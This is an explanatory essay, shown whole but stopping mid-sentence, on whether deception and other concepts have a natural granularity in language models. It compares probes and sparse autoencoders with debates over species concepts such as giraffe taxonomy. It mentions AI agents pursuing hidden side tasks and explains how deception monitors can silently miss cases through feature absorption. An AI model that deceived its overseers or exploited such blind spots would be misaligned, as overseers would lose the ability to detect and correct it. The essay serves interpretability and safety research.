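# Do Safety-Relevant Concepts Inside Neural Networks Have a Natural Granularity?

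## What the question asks, and the tools that raise it

A concept monitor is a program that reads the internal state of an AI model while the model runs and raises an alarm when a chosen concept appears there. Safety researchers would like one for deception. Anyone building it has to decide early on whether it needs one detector or twenty. A bluff in a game, a forged document and a denial of a hidden goal all count as deception in ordinary speech, but they may have little in common inside a neural network.

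Published work supports both answers. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for sixteen kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs and forgeries. They advise organisations to decide which kinds they fear and deploy matching detectors. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) instead trained broad detectors on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehood. The best of these also caught AI agents pursuing hidden side tasks during long jobs with software tools, which look quite unlike most of the training data. But this team looked only for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and left out misleading truths and the intent to deceive, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception.

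The sixteen kinds come from a 1991 taxonomy of human deception, and the 28 families follow the datasets and methods from which the researchers assembled their collection, so neither number was found by examining a network. A more ambitious hope is that deception is divided in some particular way inside the model, and that a good enough instrument would show where the divisions lie. If so, researchers could discover the right grain for a monitor, meaning how finely it divides a concept into units. If not, the grain is a design choice, which engineers can make well or badly but can't check against a correct value as they could a measurement. Biologists have argued for far longer over a similar question, where one species ends and the next begins, and several of their arguments apply here.

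### Activations, directions and probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each token (a word or piece of a word). This list is called the activation. It defines a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is a line in that space. Much of the research on model internals assumes that concepts correspond to directions, so that an activation is roughly a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present in the text. A property that the model represents this way is called a feature, whether or not anyone has found it.

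The simplest tool for finding one is a probe, a classifier trained on activations to detect a labelled concept. Natarajan and colleagues took a small set of factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and fed them to Google's open model Gemma 2 9B as though they were the model's own replies. Each statement appeared once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. The researchers averaged the activations at one layer over each reply, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement turned out to be true. They then fitted a logistic regression to tell the two conditions apart. The regression assigns a weight to each number in the activation. These weights define a direction, and the probe's score for a new text depends on how far the text's activation lies along it.

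A probe returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Researchers can compare probes without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across ten test sets, the generic honest-or-deceptive probe averaged 0.689, and the best single probe that Natarajan and colleagues could select averaged 0.721. When they picked the best probe from the taxonomy separately for each test set, the average rose to 0.797. That last figure is optimistic because they picked the probes after seeing the results, but their experiments on synthetic data suggest that the gain is attainable when the type of deception is known beforehand.

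Probes cannot settle the question of grain on their own, because whoever labels the training data chooses the grain. A trainer who gives bluffs and forgeries the same label gets one direction, but would get two by labeling them separately. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses what the probe detects. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a linear probe can already read many properties of the input from networks with random weights.

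### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so researchers hoped it would show how a model itself divides up concepts. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. This design is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them, as long as only a few are present at any one time.

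Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the tool as two equations:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the activation. The first equation, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned offset, and the function σ then sets negative values to zero. The result, f(x), is a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number belongs to one latent, and a latent "fires" on a text when its number is above zero. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each latent's number by that latent's direction (one column of the matrix W_dec), then adds the results and a constant to produce a rebuilt activation, x̂.

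Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this term stops the encoder from producing sparse labels that fail to preserve the activation. The second term is the sparsity penalty. S measures how much the latents fire, commonly as the sum of their values, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction error. Without the penalty, an SAE could spread every activation over thousands of latents, none of which would have to mean anything to a human. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many latents can fire on each input.

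The researcher chooses two settings that matter for everything that follows: the dictionary size (the number of latents) and the strength of the pressure towards sparsity. The loss has no term for meaning, and the standard version also has none for how the model later uses the activation.

A latent is an entry in a tool's dictionary, with a direction and a rule for when it fires, while a feature is a property that the model represents. Shi and colleagues keep the two words apart because researchers are trying to establish whether latents match features. Researchers choose the number of latents, but the number of features in a trained language model is unknown. Many papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake a fact about the dictionary for a fact about the model. The distinction also matters in practice, because Anthropic tried SAEs as a working tool in the alignment assessment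 of its model Claude Opus 4.6.

### One latent becomes three

The problem of granularity appeared in one of the first large studies. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained dictionaries of many sizes on the same layer of a very small language model. One of the 512 latents in the smallest dictionary fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, three latents replaced it. One fired mostly on letters in base64 strings and another on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text (ASCII). The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more for base64. The researchers named this effect feature splitting.

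The split between the letter latent and the digit latent helps to predict text, so it is not obviously an accident of the tool. Both latents raise the probability of largely the same next tokens, but after a digit, another digit becomes less likely. Bricken and colleagues trace this to how the input is divided into tokens. Two neighbouring digits would normally have formed a single token, so a digit standing alone is evidence that no digit follows. Still, hardly anyone would have listed "digit inside base64" among the concepts a language model ought to have. The refinement also need not form a tree, because latents at one size may both split and merge at the next.

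In a related fault called absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with S failed to fire on "short", which had its own latent. A monitor that relied on the general latent would miss those cases with no visible sign of failure.

Bricken and colleagues offered a hopeful interpretation of splitting. They conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that the method would return if the dictionary could be unlimited in size. A small dictionary would then be a summary of the true features, covering roughly the same content less specifically, and choosing the right size would matter less than it seems. They took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

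Leask and colleagues turned this hope into a testable definition. They call units canonical if they are unique (no rival set would do as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (none divides into smaller units), and they argue that SAEs do not find such a set. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might hold six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and it would take two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can hold nine latents, one for every combination, so that a single latent describes the blue square. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although there are only six underlying features. In a dictionary for the language model GPT-2, the researchers broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, famous people and Germany, among others. Adding latents had produced compounds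 as well as finer parts. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) have since defended the conjecture in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations are sparse sums over a fixed set of features, and those features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then the economical dictionary is unique. No other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer latents active at once, and any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many on some inputs. They infer that general latents which disappear as dictionaries grow should return once the dictionaries are large enough. In one of their tests, a latent for words beginning with "a" did so. But this temporary loss did not occur when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents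 per text as the largest, which suggests that too tight a limit on active latents caused the splitting. The proof does not show that its premise holds for any real network, and the experiments used embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, rather than the chat models that a deception monitor would watch. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) is less encouraging. It derives splitting and absorption from the properties of optimal dictionaries, so better training alone would not remove them.

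Refinement may also never end. A coastline's measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests whether the number of features found in a network likewise keeps growing as the dictionary gets larger. The test used small networks of 64 hidden neurons on an artificial task, where the number of meaningful features has a known limit. The feature count levelled off with a moderate sparsity penalty but kept rising at every dictionary size tried with a weak one. The researchers could tell which count to trust because they had designed the task, but there is no known limit to check against for deception in a large language model.

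### Three meanings of "natural"

To say that a concept has a natural grain could mean at least three things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Natural granularity could mean that the activations a model computes on many deceptive texts fall into separate clusters with little in between. The clusters would then be the natural units. This is a statistical claim, and it depends on which texts are used.

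The claim could also be about use, meaning that the natural units are the ones the model computes with. Evidence for this has to come from interventions, in which researchers change one unit inside the running model and check that the model's behaviour changes as the unit's supposed role predicts. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels, and a successful probe supports only the lower ones. Claims about causal use rank near the top, just below accounts that correctly predict the results of interventions they were not fitted to.

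In the remaining sense, units are natural if they are stable, meaning that they reappear when the dictionary size, the random starting point or the algorithm changes. Bricken and colleagues rely on this idea when they treat the recurrence of similar latents in a second, separately trained model as evidence that the latents are "real".

Gaps, use and stability can imply different granularities, and Shi and colleagues collect several cases in which they do. In one artificial case, researchers drew points from two round clouds in a 100-dimensional space, so the data had two sources and no finer structure. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents still achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Choosing the number of latents by loss would therefore give far more than the number of clouds.

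Another case shows that a prominent pattern in the activations may have little effect on the model's output. At one site in a network, the direction along which activations varied most had no detectable effect on the output when researchers altered it anywhere after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction. A variant trained to preserve the model's output, either alone or along with its activations, used two.

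A feature may be stable across methods even if the network doesn't use it, because the methods may both have picked up a regularity in the text that the network merely passes along. To test for this, Bricken and colleagues scrambled their model's weights and trained a dictionary on the scrambled model. The dictionary still produced many clear latents for single tokens such as "file" and "nature", with no learned computation behind them, although the researchers could make little sense of the other latents. A model may also use something that dictionaries have no fixed way of dividing. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and when researchers transplanted only that circle from one run of the model to another, they reproduced most of the effect of transplanting the whole layer. A circle needs two dimensions, but each SAE latent has a single direction, so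 a dictionary can cover the circle with a handful of latents or with dozens, each responding to a short arc. This example is open to dispute, because correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into too small a space can produce a similar circle.

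## How biologists disagree about what a species is

Biologists have several tests for whether two populations belong to one species, and these sometimes disagree about the same animals, much as the tests of gaps, use and stability can disagree about features. Mallet, Seixas and Thawornwattana (2021), in *Species, Concepts of*, review the definitions biologists have proposed since Darwin and find that none has won general acceptance.

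### Four ways to define a species

The best-known definition is the biological species concept, which the zoologist Ernst Mayr popularised. It defines a species as a group of populations that interbreed with one another but not with other such groups. *On the Importance of Being Ernst Mayr*, published after Mayr's death in 2005, describes it as by far the most widely used of about twenty competing definitions.

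Defining species by interbreeding is appealing partly because it corrects mistakes that come from judging by appearance. In some swallowtail butterflies, the females take several forms, each mimicking a different foul-tasting species. A taxonomist judging by colour would call the forms separate species, but they all belong to one interbreeding group. A taxonomist could also make the opposite mistake and group together certain fruit flies that look identical but rarely, if ever, mate with one another.

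The definition fails for organisms that reproduce without sex. Bdelloid rotifers, which are microscopic animals, fall into recognisable groups although they do not interbreed. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who helped to develop the concept, concluded that asexual organisms have no species. Oaks pose the opposite problem, because different kinds growing side by side often hybridise yet remain distinct. When two populations never meet, biologists have to guess whether they would interbreed. Crossing them in captivity does not answer the question, because many animals that do not interbreed in the wild hybridise freely in zoos.

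The oaks led Leigh Van Valen to propose an ecological concept in 1976, which defines a species as a group that occupies its own niche. This definition also covers the rotifers, whose intermediate forms may have died out through competition. But many plant-eating insects have stable populations that feed on different host plants and can often interbreed where they meet. Taxonomists have mostly declined to name these populations species, even though they have separate niches.

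Phylogenetic concepts rely on descent. In one version, a species must be monophyletic, meaning that it consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. But a tree of descent contains such groups at every level, from a few related populations up to all birds, so monophyly does not determine which level is the species. Joel Cracraft instead defined a species as the smallest group that differs from all others in some fixed, inherited trait. Some taxonomists have accepted a difference of a single DNA base as enough. Many *Heliconius* species have more than thirty geographic subspecies, all easy to tell apart, and Cracraft's rule could make each of them a species. Applied strictly, it could even make a single mutant a species. Cracraft excluded such cases by requiring a species to have a parental pattern of ancestry and descent, but Mallet and colleagues object that this resembles the interbreeding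 test he wanted to avoid.

The remaining approach, called phenetic, ignores how the groups arose and defines a species as a cluster of organisms that resemble one another across many measured traits. Hospitals have long identified microbes this way, using sets of biochemical tests, and the resulting groups help doctors predict which microbes cause disease and which antibiotics will work. But a phenetic taxonomist who measured too few traits would split the swallowtail females into separate species and lump the fruit flies into one.

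Mallet's own genotypic cluster criterion uses genes to avoid both errors. A biologist samples organisms living in one place and checks whether their combinations of genes form one cluster or two. The swallowtail females form one cluster because the genes for their mimetic wing patterns combine more or less at random with unrelated genes elsewhere in the genome. When a sample contains two populations, particular versions of unrelated genes tend to occur together, which produces two clusters. The answer can depend on where the biologist samples. Two kinds of European toad in the genus *Bombina* blend into a single cluster in most of the zones where they meet but form two clusters in others.

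### Lumping and splitting

Taxonomists who prefer a few broad species are known as lumpers, and those who prefer many narrow ones as splitters. The number of species they count can also depend on how they define a species. *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues, 2004) compiled published cases in which biologists had classified the same group of organisms under both a phylogenetic concept and some other one. Surveys using the phylogenetic concept found 48% more species, with correspondingly smaller populations and ranges. Biologists had chosen to reclassify these groups, so the figure may not hold for all organisms.

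For much of the twentieth century, zoologists merged doubtful species into larger ones, and the number of recognised species fell. It began to rise again as Cracraft's rule spread. Mallet and colleagues report that the number of primate species doubled, and that most such increases came from promoting known subspecies and populations to species. They call this taxonomic inflation and take it as evidence that the species rank has no objective basis, because a real unit should not change rank with fashion. A splitter could reply that the earlier lumping was the error. Mallet and colleagues' argument is stronger for a group like the mallard ducks, where current authorities recognise about ten species but, they say, another treatment might easily have five or fifteen.

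The species count also has legal and financial consequences. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, which classifies species by extinction risk. Species with small populations or ranges are more likely to be listed as threatened. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* points out that splitting species therefore greatly increases the number that qualify as threatened.

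### One giraffe or four

For about half a century, most zoologists treated all giraffes as one species, usually with nine subspecies. IUCN's giraffe specialists at first kept this view as an "interim consensus", pending a full review of the evidence. Their review, *An evaluation of the taxonomic status of giraffe (Giraffa spp.)*, published in August 2025, recognises four species: the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffes. The reviewers graded each candidate group on its physical traits, genetic divergence and geography, and looked for agreement among these lines of evidence.

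There is both anatomical and genetic evidence that the four groups of giraffes are separate. A study of 515 skulls found that the hornlike growths on giraffes' heads differ among the groups (New York Times, 2025). Northern giraffes, for example, have a tall growth above the forehead, while giraffes in southern Africa have only a low bump. *Limited introgression supports division of giraffe into four species* (Winter, Fennessy and Janke, 2018) estimates from genetic data that fewer than one giraffe per generation moves between groups and breeds there.

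Another study behind the decision is harder to interpret. Bertola, Quinn and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 90 wild giraffes for *Giraffe lineages are shaped by major ancient admixture events* (2024). They found strongly differentiated lineages that began to split about 280,000 years ago. They also found that the reticulated giraffe arose from a nearly equal mixture of the northern lineage and an ancestor related to the Masai and southern giraffes. Rasmus Heller, one of the senior authors, told The New York Times that one could conclude from the evidence that there are several species, or not. In the University of Copenhagen's *Gene flow in giraffes and what it means for their conservation* (2024), Heller declined to give a number, saying that biologists have no agreed concept of a species.

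Fred Bercovitch, a conservation scientist, thinks the IUCN team recognised too few species, and would recognise eight. Petzold and Hassanin (2020), in *A comparative approach for species delimitation based on multiple methods*, applied a range of genetic methods to the available giraffe DNA and got results from two species to six. They favoured three. They did not count the reticulated giraffe as a separate species, partly because they found no variants in its nuclear genes that all reticulated giraffes share and other giraffes lack.

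Most of the researchers accept that the main giraffe lineages are distinct and have interbred, and much of their disagreement is about what these facts imply. *Genomic analysis reveals limited hybridization among three giraffe species in Kenya* (Coimbra, Winter and colleagues, 2023) covers a country where three of the four proposed species live close together. Its analysis of 128 genomes found traces of past mixing but no statistically significant gene flow today, and it concludes that the lineages are effectively isolated and that the four-species classification is sound. Heller's team gave more weight to the past mixing and to the fact that different lineages still interbreed in captivity.

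The official lists did not change at the same time either. In a November report, the Convention on Migratory Species, or CMS (2025), used the four-species classification and noted that the Red List assessment still covered a single species and was due for review in 2026. The choice of classification matters most for the northern giraffe, which has 7,037 animals compared with 68,837 for the southern. Counting all giraffes together makes it easy to miss how few northern ones remain. But a separate plan for the northern giraffe would make sense whether it is a species or a subspecies, and Bertola and colleagues recommend managing the lineages separately without taking a position on their rank.

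### A definition that all sides could share

De Queiroz (2005) argues in *A Unified Concept of Species and Its Consequences* that the rival definitions all treat a species as a segment of a lineage, which is a series of populations linked by descent through time. De Queiroz makes separate evolution the only property such a lineage must have to be a species. He treats barriers to interbreeding, fixed differences and monophyly as evidence that two lineages have separated.

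This helps to explain why the criteria conflict. *A foundation monograph of Ipomoea (Convolvulaceae) in the New World*, a study of the morning glories and their relatives, sets out the reasoning. As lineages diverge, they can acquire distinguishing traits, their own ecology and, eventually, monophyly. Some of these changes may never happen, and the others can happen at different times and in no regular order. Giraffes and okapis diverged so long ago that every criterion separates them, while the giraffe lineages diverged more recently and satisfy only some of the criteria.

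The proposal lets biologists combine kinds of evidence that they had treated as competing definitions, much as the IUCN reviewers did. It also fits a suggestion by the geneticist Jody Hey, quoted in *Advances in biodiversity*, that much of what seems to be a debate about what species are may actually be about how to identify them.

The definition gives less help with difficult cases. Whether the reticulated giraffe counts as evolving separately depends on how much interbreeding a biologist will overlook and over what period, and the definition sets no limit on either. Mallet and colleagues complain that de Queiroz sidesteps the problem by not specifying where on the continuum of divergence a species begins. The *Ipomoea* monograph accepts the unified concept as a theory but acknowledges that some decisions will depend on taxonomic judgement.

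The small beetle *Ceracis tabellifer* has populations in Africa and in the American tropics. Under de Queiroz's definition, they could be separate species even if nobody could tell them apart. *Two Invaders Instead of One* keeps them as one species until there is molecular evidence, because living on different continents does not prove that they are evolving separately. Even with that evidence, biologists would have to decide how much molecular difference is enough. De Queiroz's definition settles the cases where lineages separated long ago, which biologists seldom disagreed about in practice, but they can still disagree about lineages that are in the process of separating.

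### Three views of what a species is

Realists hold that species exist independently of taxonomists and are basic units of biology, as cells and organisms are. Their best evidence comes from species that live in the same place. Two naturalists who survey the same wood will usually sort its birds into the same species. The birds maintain these divisions by choosing mates of their own kind, and would do so even if no one had named them. Knowing a bird's species also lets a naturalist predict its song, diet and anatomy.

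Pluralists accept that such groups are real but deny that there is one correct way to divide up life. The philosopher Marc Ereshefsky argues that interbreeding, ecological selection and common descent are different processes that produce different kinds of lineage, and doubts that the word "species" names a single category. The philosopher John Dupré goes further and considers classifications that serve purposes outside evolutionary biology equally legitimate. The oaks are a good case for pluralism, because a biologist tracing how genes spread may need to treat several kinds as one group, while an ecologist has reason to keep them apart, and neither is mistaken. Hey's suggestion is the natural reply to pluralists, since two tests that give different results may still be imperfect tests for the same thing.

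Mallet and colleagues defend a third view, that the species rank is a useful convention. They accept that there are gaps between populations and that species are fairly objective within a local community, but they doubt that this objectivity extends across continents and through geological time. Neighbouring populations may grade into one another across a whole continent, and every lineage is continuous with its ancestors, so any boundary in space or time is partly a choice. Interbreeding between species also differs only in degree from interbreeding within them. Mallet has therefore suggested counting two genetically distinct populations that live side by side as separate species if gene flow between them is below about 1% per generation. Mallet and colleagues note that biologists agreed on the metre and the kilogram and could agree on units of biodiversity too, but admit that this has not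 happened.

The case of the giraffe supports a position between realism and conventionalism. Researchers discovered the main lineages and could have been wrong about them. The decision to call those lineages species, and not to divide them into more than four, also depended on how much difference the reviewers required between species.

### The same positions on features

A realist about features believes that a network has a definite set of them, which better tools would reveal. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about an idealized set of features is realist, and Peng and colleagues prove that a single best dictionary exists under certain conditions. The strong feature hypothesis is the larger claim that everything a network computes consists of operations on directions, each of which stands for one concept a person could understand. If it were true, safety researchers could in principle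 list all of a model's features and check whether any was dangerous.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect realism to hold for at least some concepts. It holds that distant parts of the world affect one another mainly through a small amount of summary information. For example, one can predict how hard a gas will push on a piston from its pressure, without knowing the position of every molecule. Any system that learns to predict the world efficiently would benefit from learning the same summaries, so a network and a person might independently form the same concept of a tree. Similar latents recur in separately trained models, which fits the hypothesis but does not establish it. Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not determine a single natural granularity. "Dog" and "greyhound" could both be useful summaries at different levels,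 just as monophyletic groups exist at every level of a family tree.

The dog example is also a problem for the strong feature hypothesis. If nobody can say whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, a list of simple concepts has no definite length. A larger dictionary does not solve this, because a large enough one could give each training example its own latent and explain nothing. Some units may also have no meaning outside the computation that uses them. For example, a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step has an exact function but need not correspond to anything in the program's input.

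A further objection, which bears directly on deception, is that a system can act as though it had a goal without representing that goal anywhere. Many of a bacterium's behaviours help it reproduce, but nothing inside it represents reproduction as a goal. A chess program may choose a move because a search through many positions favoured it, and then no single internal state contains the reason. If some deceptive behaviour arises this way, there will be no deception feature for a monitor to detect at any granularity. This is compatible with the evidence that many concepts correspond to directions, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a catalogue of directions would be complete, which a safety guarantee based on checking every feature would need.

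If pluralism holds for features, there would be several correct ways to divide up one network. Clusters of activations might be the right units for describing how a set of texts varies, while the units that later layers respond to might be right for predicting the effect of an intervention. Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a dictionary size that suits the task is compatible with both pluralism and conventionalism. A pluralist would expect each task to have a correct granularity that researchers could find. A conventionalist would say that even someone who knew the task and every fact about the network might still have to choose a cut-off, as Mallet does with gene flow.

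### Where the comparison breaks down

Biologists have already extended the species debate to other units. *Cell types as species* applies it to the kinds of cell in a body, and separates what a type is from the criteria for recognising one. Cells descend from other cells, but features do not reproduce or form populations, and no exchange of genes holds the activations for one concept together. Realists about species can point to a process that maintains the boundaries whether or not anyone studies them, while realists about features have to find some other process that does this.

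SAEs also differ from taxonomists in what they do. A taxonomist sorts whole organisms into groups, normally placing each in one species, while an SAE splits each activation into parts. Taxonomists who disagree about how to classify giraffes still agree on what the individual animals are, whereas two SAE dictionaries can differ both in the parts they identify in an activation and in how they group similar cases.

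Interpretability has no agreed counterpart to de Queiroz's lineage either. De Queiroz could treat the rival criteria as evidence for one thing because biologists widely accept that populations split and evolve separately. Interpretability researchers have clusters, probes, recurring latents and interventions, but they do not agree on what these would be evidence for. The most promising candidate is a unit's role in the network's own computation. If later layers respond to a direction as a single unit, the direction has a kind of cohesion that does not depend on anyone's choice of dictionary. Researchers can also test this more directly than most questions about species. Biologists cannot rerun the evolution of the giraffe, but interpretability researchers can alter one direction and run the same model again on the same text, or train a new model from a different starting point.

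## The mathematics of sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to minimise a fixed loss, and how finely it divides concepts depends on that loss. In small examples, we can work out by hand which division gives the lowest loss. If that division is finer or coarser than the underlying features, its granularity comes from the SAE.

### How a general latent loses cases

Suppose a network has a general feature, the parent, and a more specific one, the child, which is present only when the parent is. The parent might be "starts with S" and the child "is the word *short*". The parent's direction, w₁, and the child's, w₂, are perpendicular unit vectors. Of every ten activations, two contain the parent alone (w₁), one contains both (w₁ + w₂) and seven contain neither.

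Two dictionaries of two latents can rebuild all of these perfectly. The faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature. The absorbing dictionary keeps the parent's direction but replaces the child's with the diagonal between them:

$$\{w_1,\; w_2\} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \left\{w_1,\; \tfrac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right\}$$

Dividing by √2 keeps the diagonal at length 1. When both features are present, the faithful dictionary needs both latents, each with the value 1. The absorbing dictionary needs only the diagonal latent, with the value √2, and the parent latent stays silent. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values, then averages:

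$$\text{faithful:}\quad 0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (1+1) = 0.40$$

$$\text{absorbing:}\quad 0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.34$$

The average number of active latents also falls, from 0.4 to 0.3. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the absorbing one has the lower loss however weak the penalty is. Its parent latent misses a third of the activations that contain the parent, and all of the missed ones contain the child.

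The parent latent still has exactly the right direction, and only its firing rule has changed. The encoder now subtracts the amount of w₂ in the activation from the amount of w₁, which leaves zero when both are present. Such a latent could still work for steering, where researchers add its direction to the activations, while failing as a monitor.

A larger dictionary would not help in this example, because a third latent pointing along w₂ would never fire. When every direction has length 1, the latents' values must add up to at least the length of the activation they rebuild. The absorbing dictionary already reaches that minimum, with totals of 1 for w₁ and √2 for w₁ + w₂.

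In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this fault and proved that each small step towards it lowers the penalty, so gradual training moves towards it. They also trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations built from four perpendicular features. The SAE learned one latent for each feature when the features occurred independently. When one feature could occur only alongside another, it learned the absorbing pair for those two, and the other two latents were unchanged.

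The fault also occurs under less idealized conditions. When the parent's strength varied slightly, the parent latent had a value of 1.00 for the parent alone but only 0.22 when the child was also present, and it did not activate if the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. In another run, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent still fell to 0.67 when both were present. A monitor whose alarm threshold was set on ordinary cases could miss these weakened ones.

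### Three colours and three shapes

The same arithmetic can merge two features when neither is more general than the other. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, each object has an L1 penalty of 2 with the six separate latents but only √2 with the nine compounds. The loss therefore favours the compounds whenever the dictionary has room for all nine.

A dictionary quickly runs out of room for compound latents. Five attributes with three values each need 15 latents if each value has its own, but 243 if each combination does. An SAE with a size between these can give the most common combinations their own latents and represent the rest with general ones. If red triangles are common enough to have their own latent, the latent for red may stop firing on them, which is another case of absorption. An SAE could divide deception the same way, with separate latents for lies about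 money and lies about health, even if the network represents deception and subject matter separately.

### First letters in a real model

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues chose a concept whose correct answer is always known, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, prompts that stated the first letters of two words and asked for the first letter of a third. They recorded the activation at the third word and trained one probe per letter on these activations. They then searched SAEs released by Google DeepMind, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, for the latent that best matched each probe.

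No SAE's letter latents performed as well as the probes. The letter latents in the sparsest SAEs gave few false alarms but missed many words, and the reverse was true in the least sparse SAEs.

The latent that fired on "short" in place of the main S latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent usually did, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off impaired the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared.

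To measure absorption more generally, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of a letter's main latents fired. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had a much larger effect on the answer than any other and its direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that were absorbed. It rose with dictionary size and with sparsity, and they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. The measure probably understates the problem, since it ignores latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents absorb a word together.

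Ordinary splitting did less harm than absorption. One SAE had separate latents for capital and lower-case L, and a monitor could use both. Absorption is harder to repair because the missing cases may be scattered over many narrow latents, which someone has to find first.

First letters are a good place to look for absorption, because "short" always starts with S. A bluff is always a deception by definition, but the network's feature for bluffs may occur without a feature for deception. If features for specific kinds of deception do occur only with a general deception feature, a deception latent would be most likely to miss the kinds common enough to have their own latents.

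### Changing the objective

Several newer designs change the loss so that absorption no longer lowers it. Matryoshka SAEs arrange the latents in nested blocks and require the smaller blocks to reconstruct the activation without the remaining latents. Suppose the smallest block in the earlier example contains only the parent latent. If that latent is inactive when both features are present, the block's average squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Absorption lowers the penalty by only 0.06λ, where λ is the penalty weight, so the faithful dictionary has the lower loss unless λ is above about 1.7.

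In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute absorption to the usual sparsity rules, which apply to each activation separately. They prove that the L1 penalty and a fixed limit on active latents both favour absorption. To counter this, they pair each latent with the one whose direction is most similar and add a penalty. The penalty is the square of the pair's cosine similarity multiplied by a term that depends on how strongly the pair fires across a batch of activations. The squared similarity is 0.5 for the absorbing dictionary but 0 for the faithful one, which therefore gets no extra penalty.

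*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the sparse autoencoder. It assigns latents to parents and allows a child latent to fire only when its parent fires, which rules out the absorbing solution.

| In the two-feature example | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average L1 penalty | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.4 | 0.3 |
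| Average error if the parent latent must rebuild alone (Matryoshka) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Squared cosine similarity of the two latents (C2R) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share of parent cases the parent latent misses | none | one third |

The choice of design also affects absorption and splitting in real models. Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and splitting but rebuilt the activations less accurately. Among the designs that kept their accuracy, C2R had the least of both. Cao and colleagues tested tree-structured SAEs on GPT-2. These did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and rebuilt the activations better, but many of their latents never fired.

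Each design also assumes something about how features are arranged. C2R treats latents with similar directions as fragments of one feature, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress distinct features that point in similar directions. A tree gives each latent only one parent, so it can't place a latent for forged invoices under both deception and invoices. Two latents can also be unrelated in meaning even if one fires only when the other does. Cao and colleagues found a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" that also fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did, so the political latent counted as a child of the time latent by the usual test. They therefore also require the directions of both parent and child to help rebuild the child's concept.

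When Jin and colleagues raised the weight of their penalty from 0.1 to 10, absorption fell steadily. They chose 5 because reconstruction began to worsen at 10. The network, layer and dictionary size stayed the same throughout, so how many cases the general latents kept depended partly on the weight the researchers chose. Reconstruction accuracy limits how high that weight can go but does not otherwise determine it. The network may still have a natural granularity, but finding it would take evidence beyond a good reconstruction.

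### When only one dictionary fits

Peng and colleagues start from an assumption about the network and ask which dictionaries could describe it. With x for the activation, as before, they assume that every activation is exactly a sum of this form:

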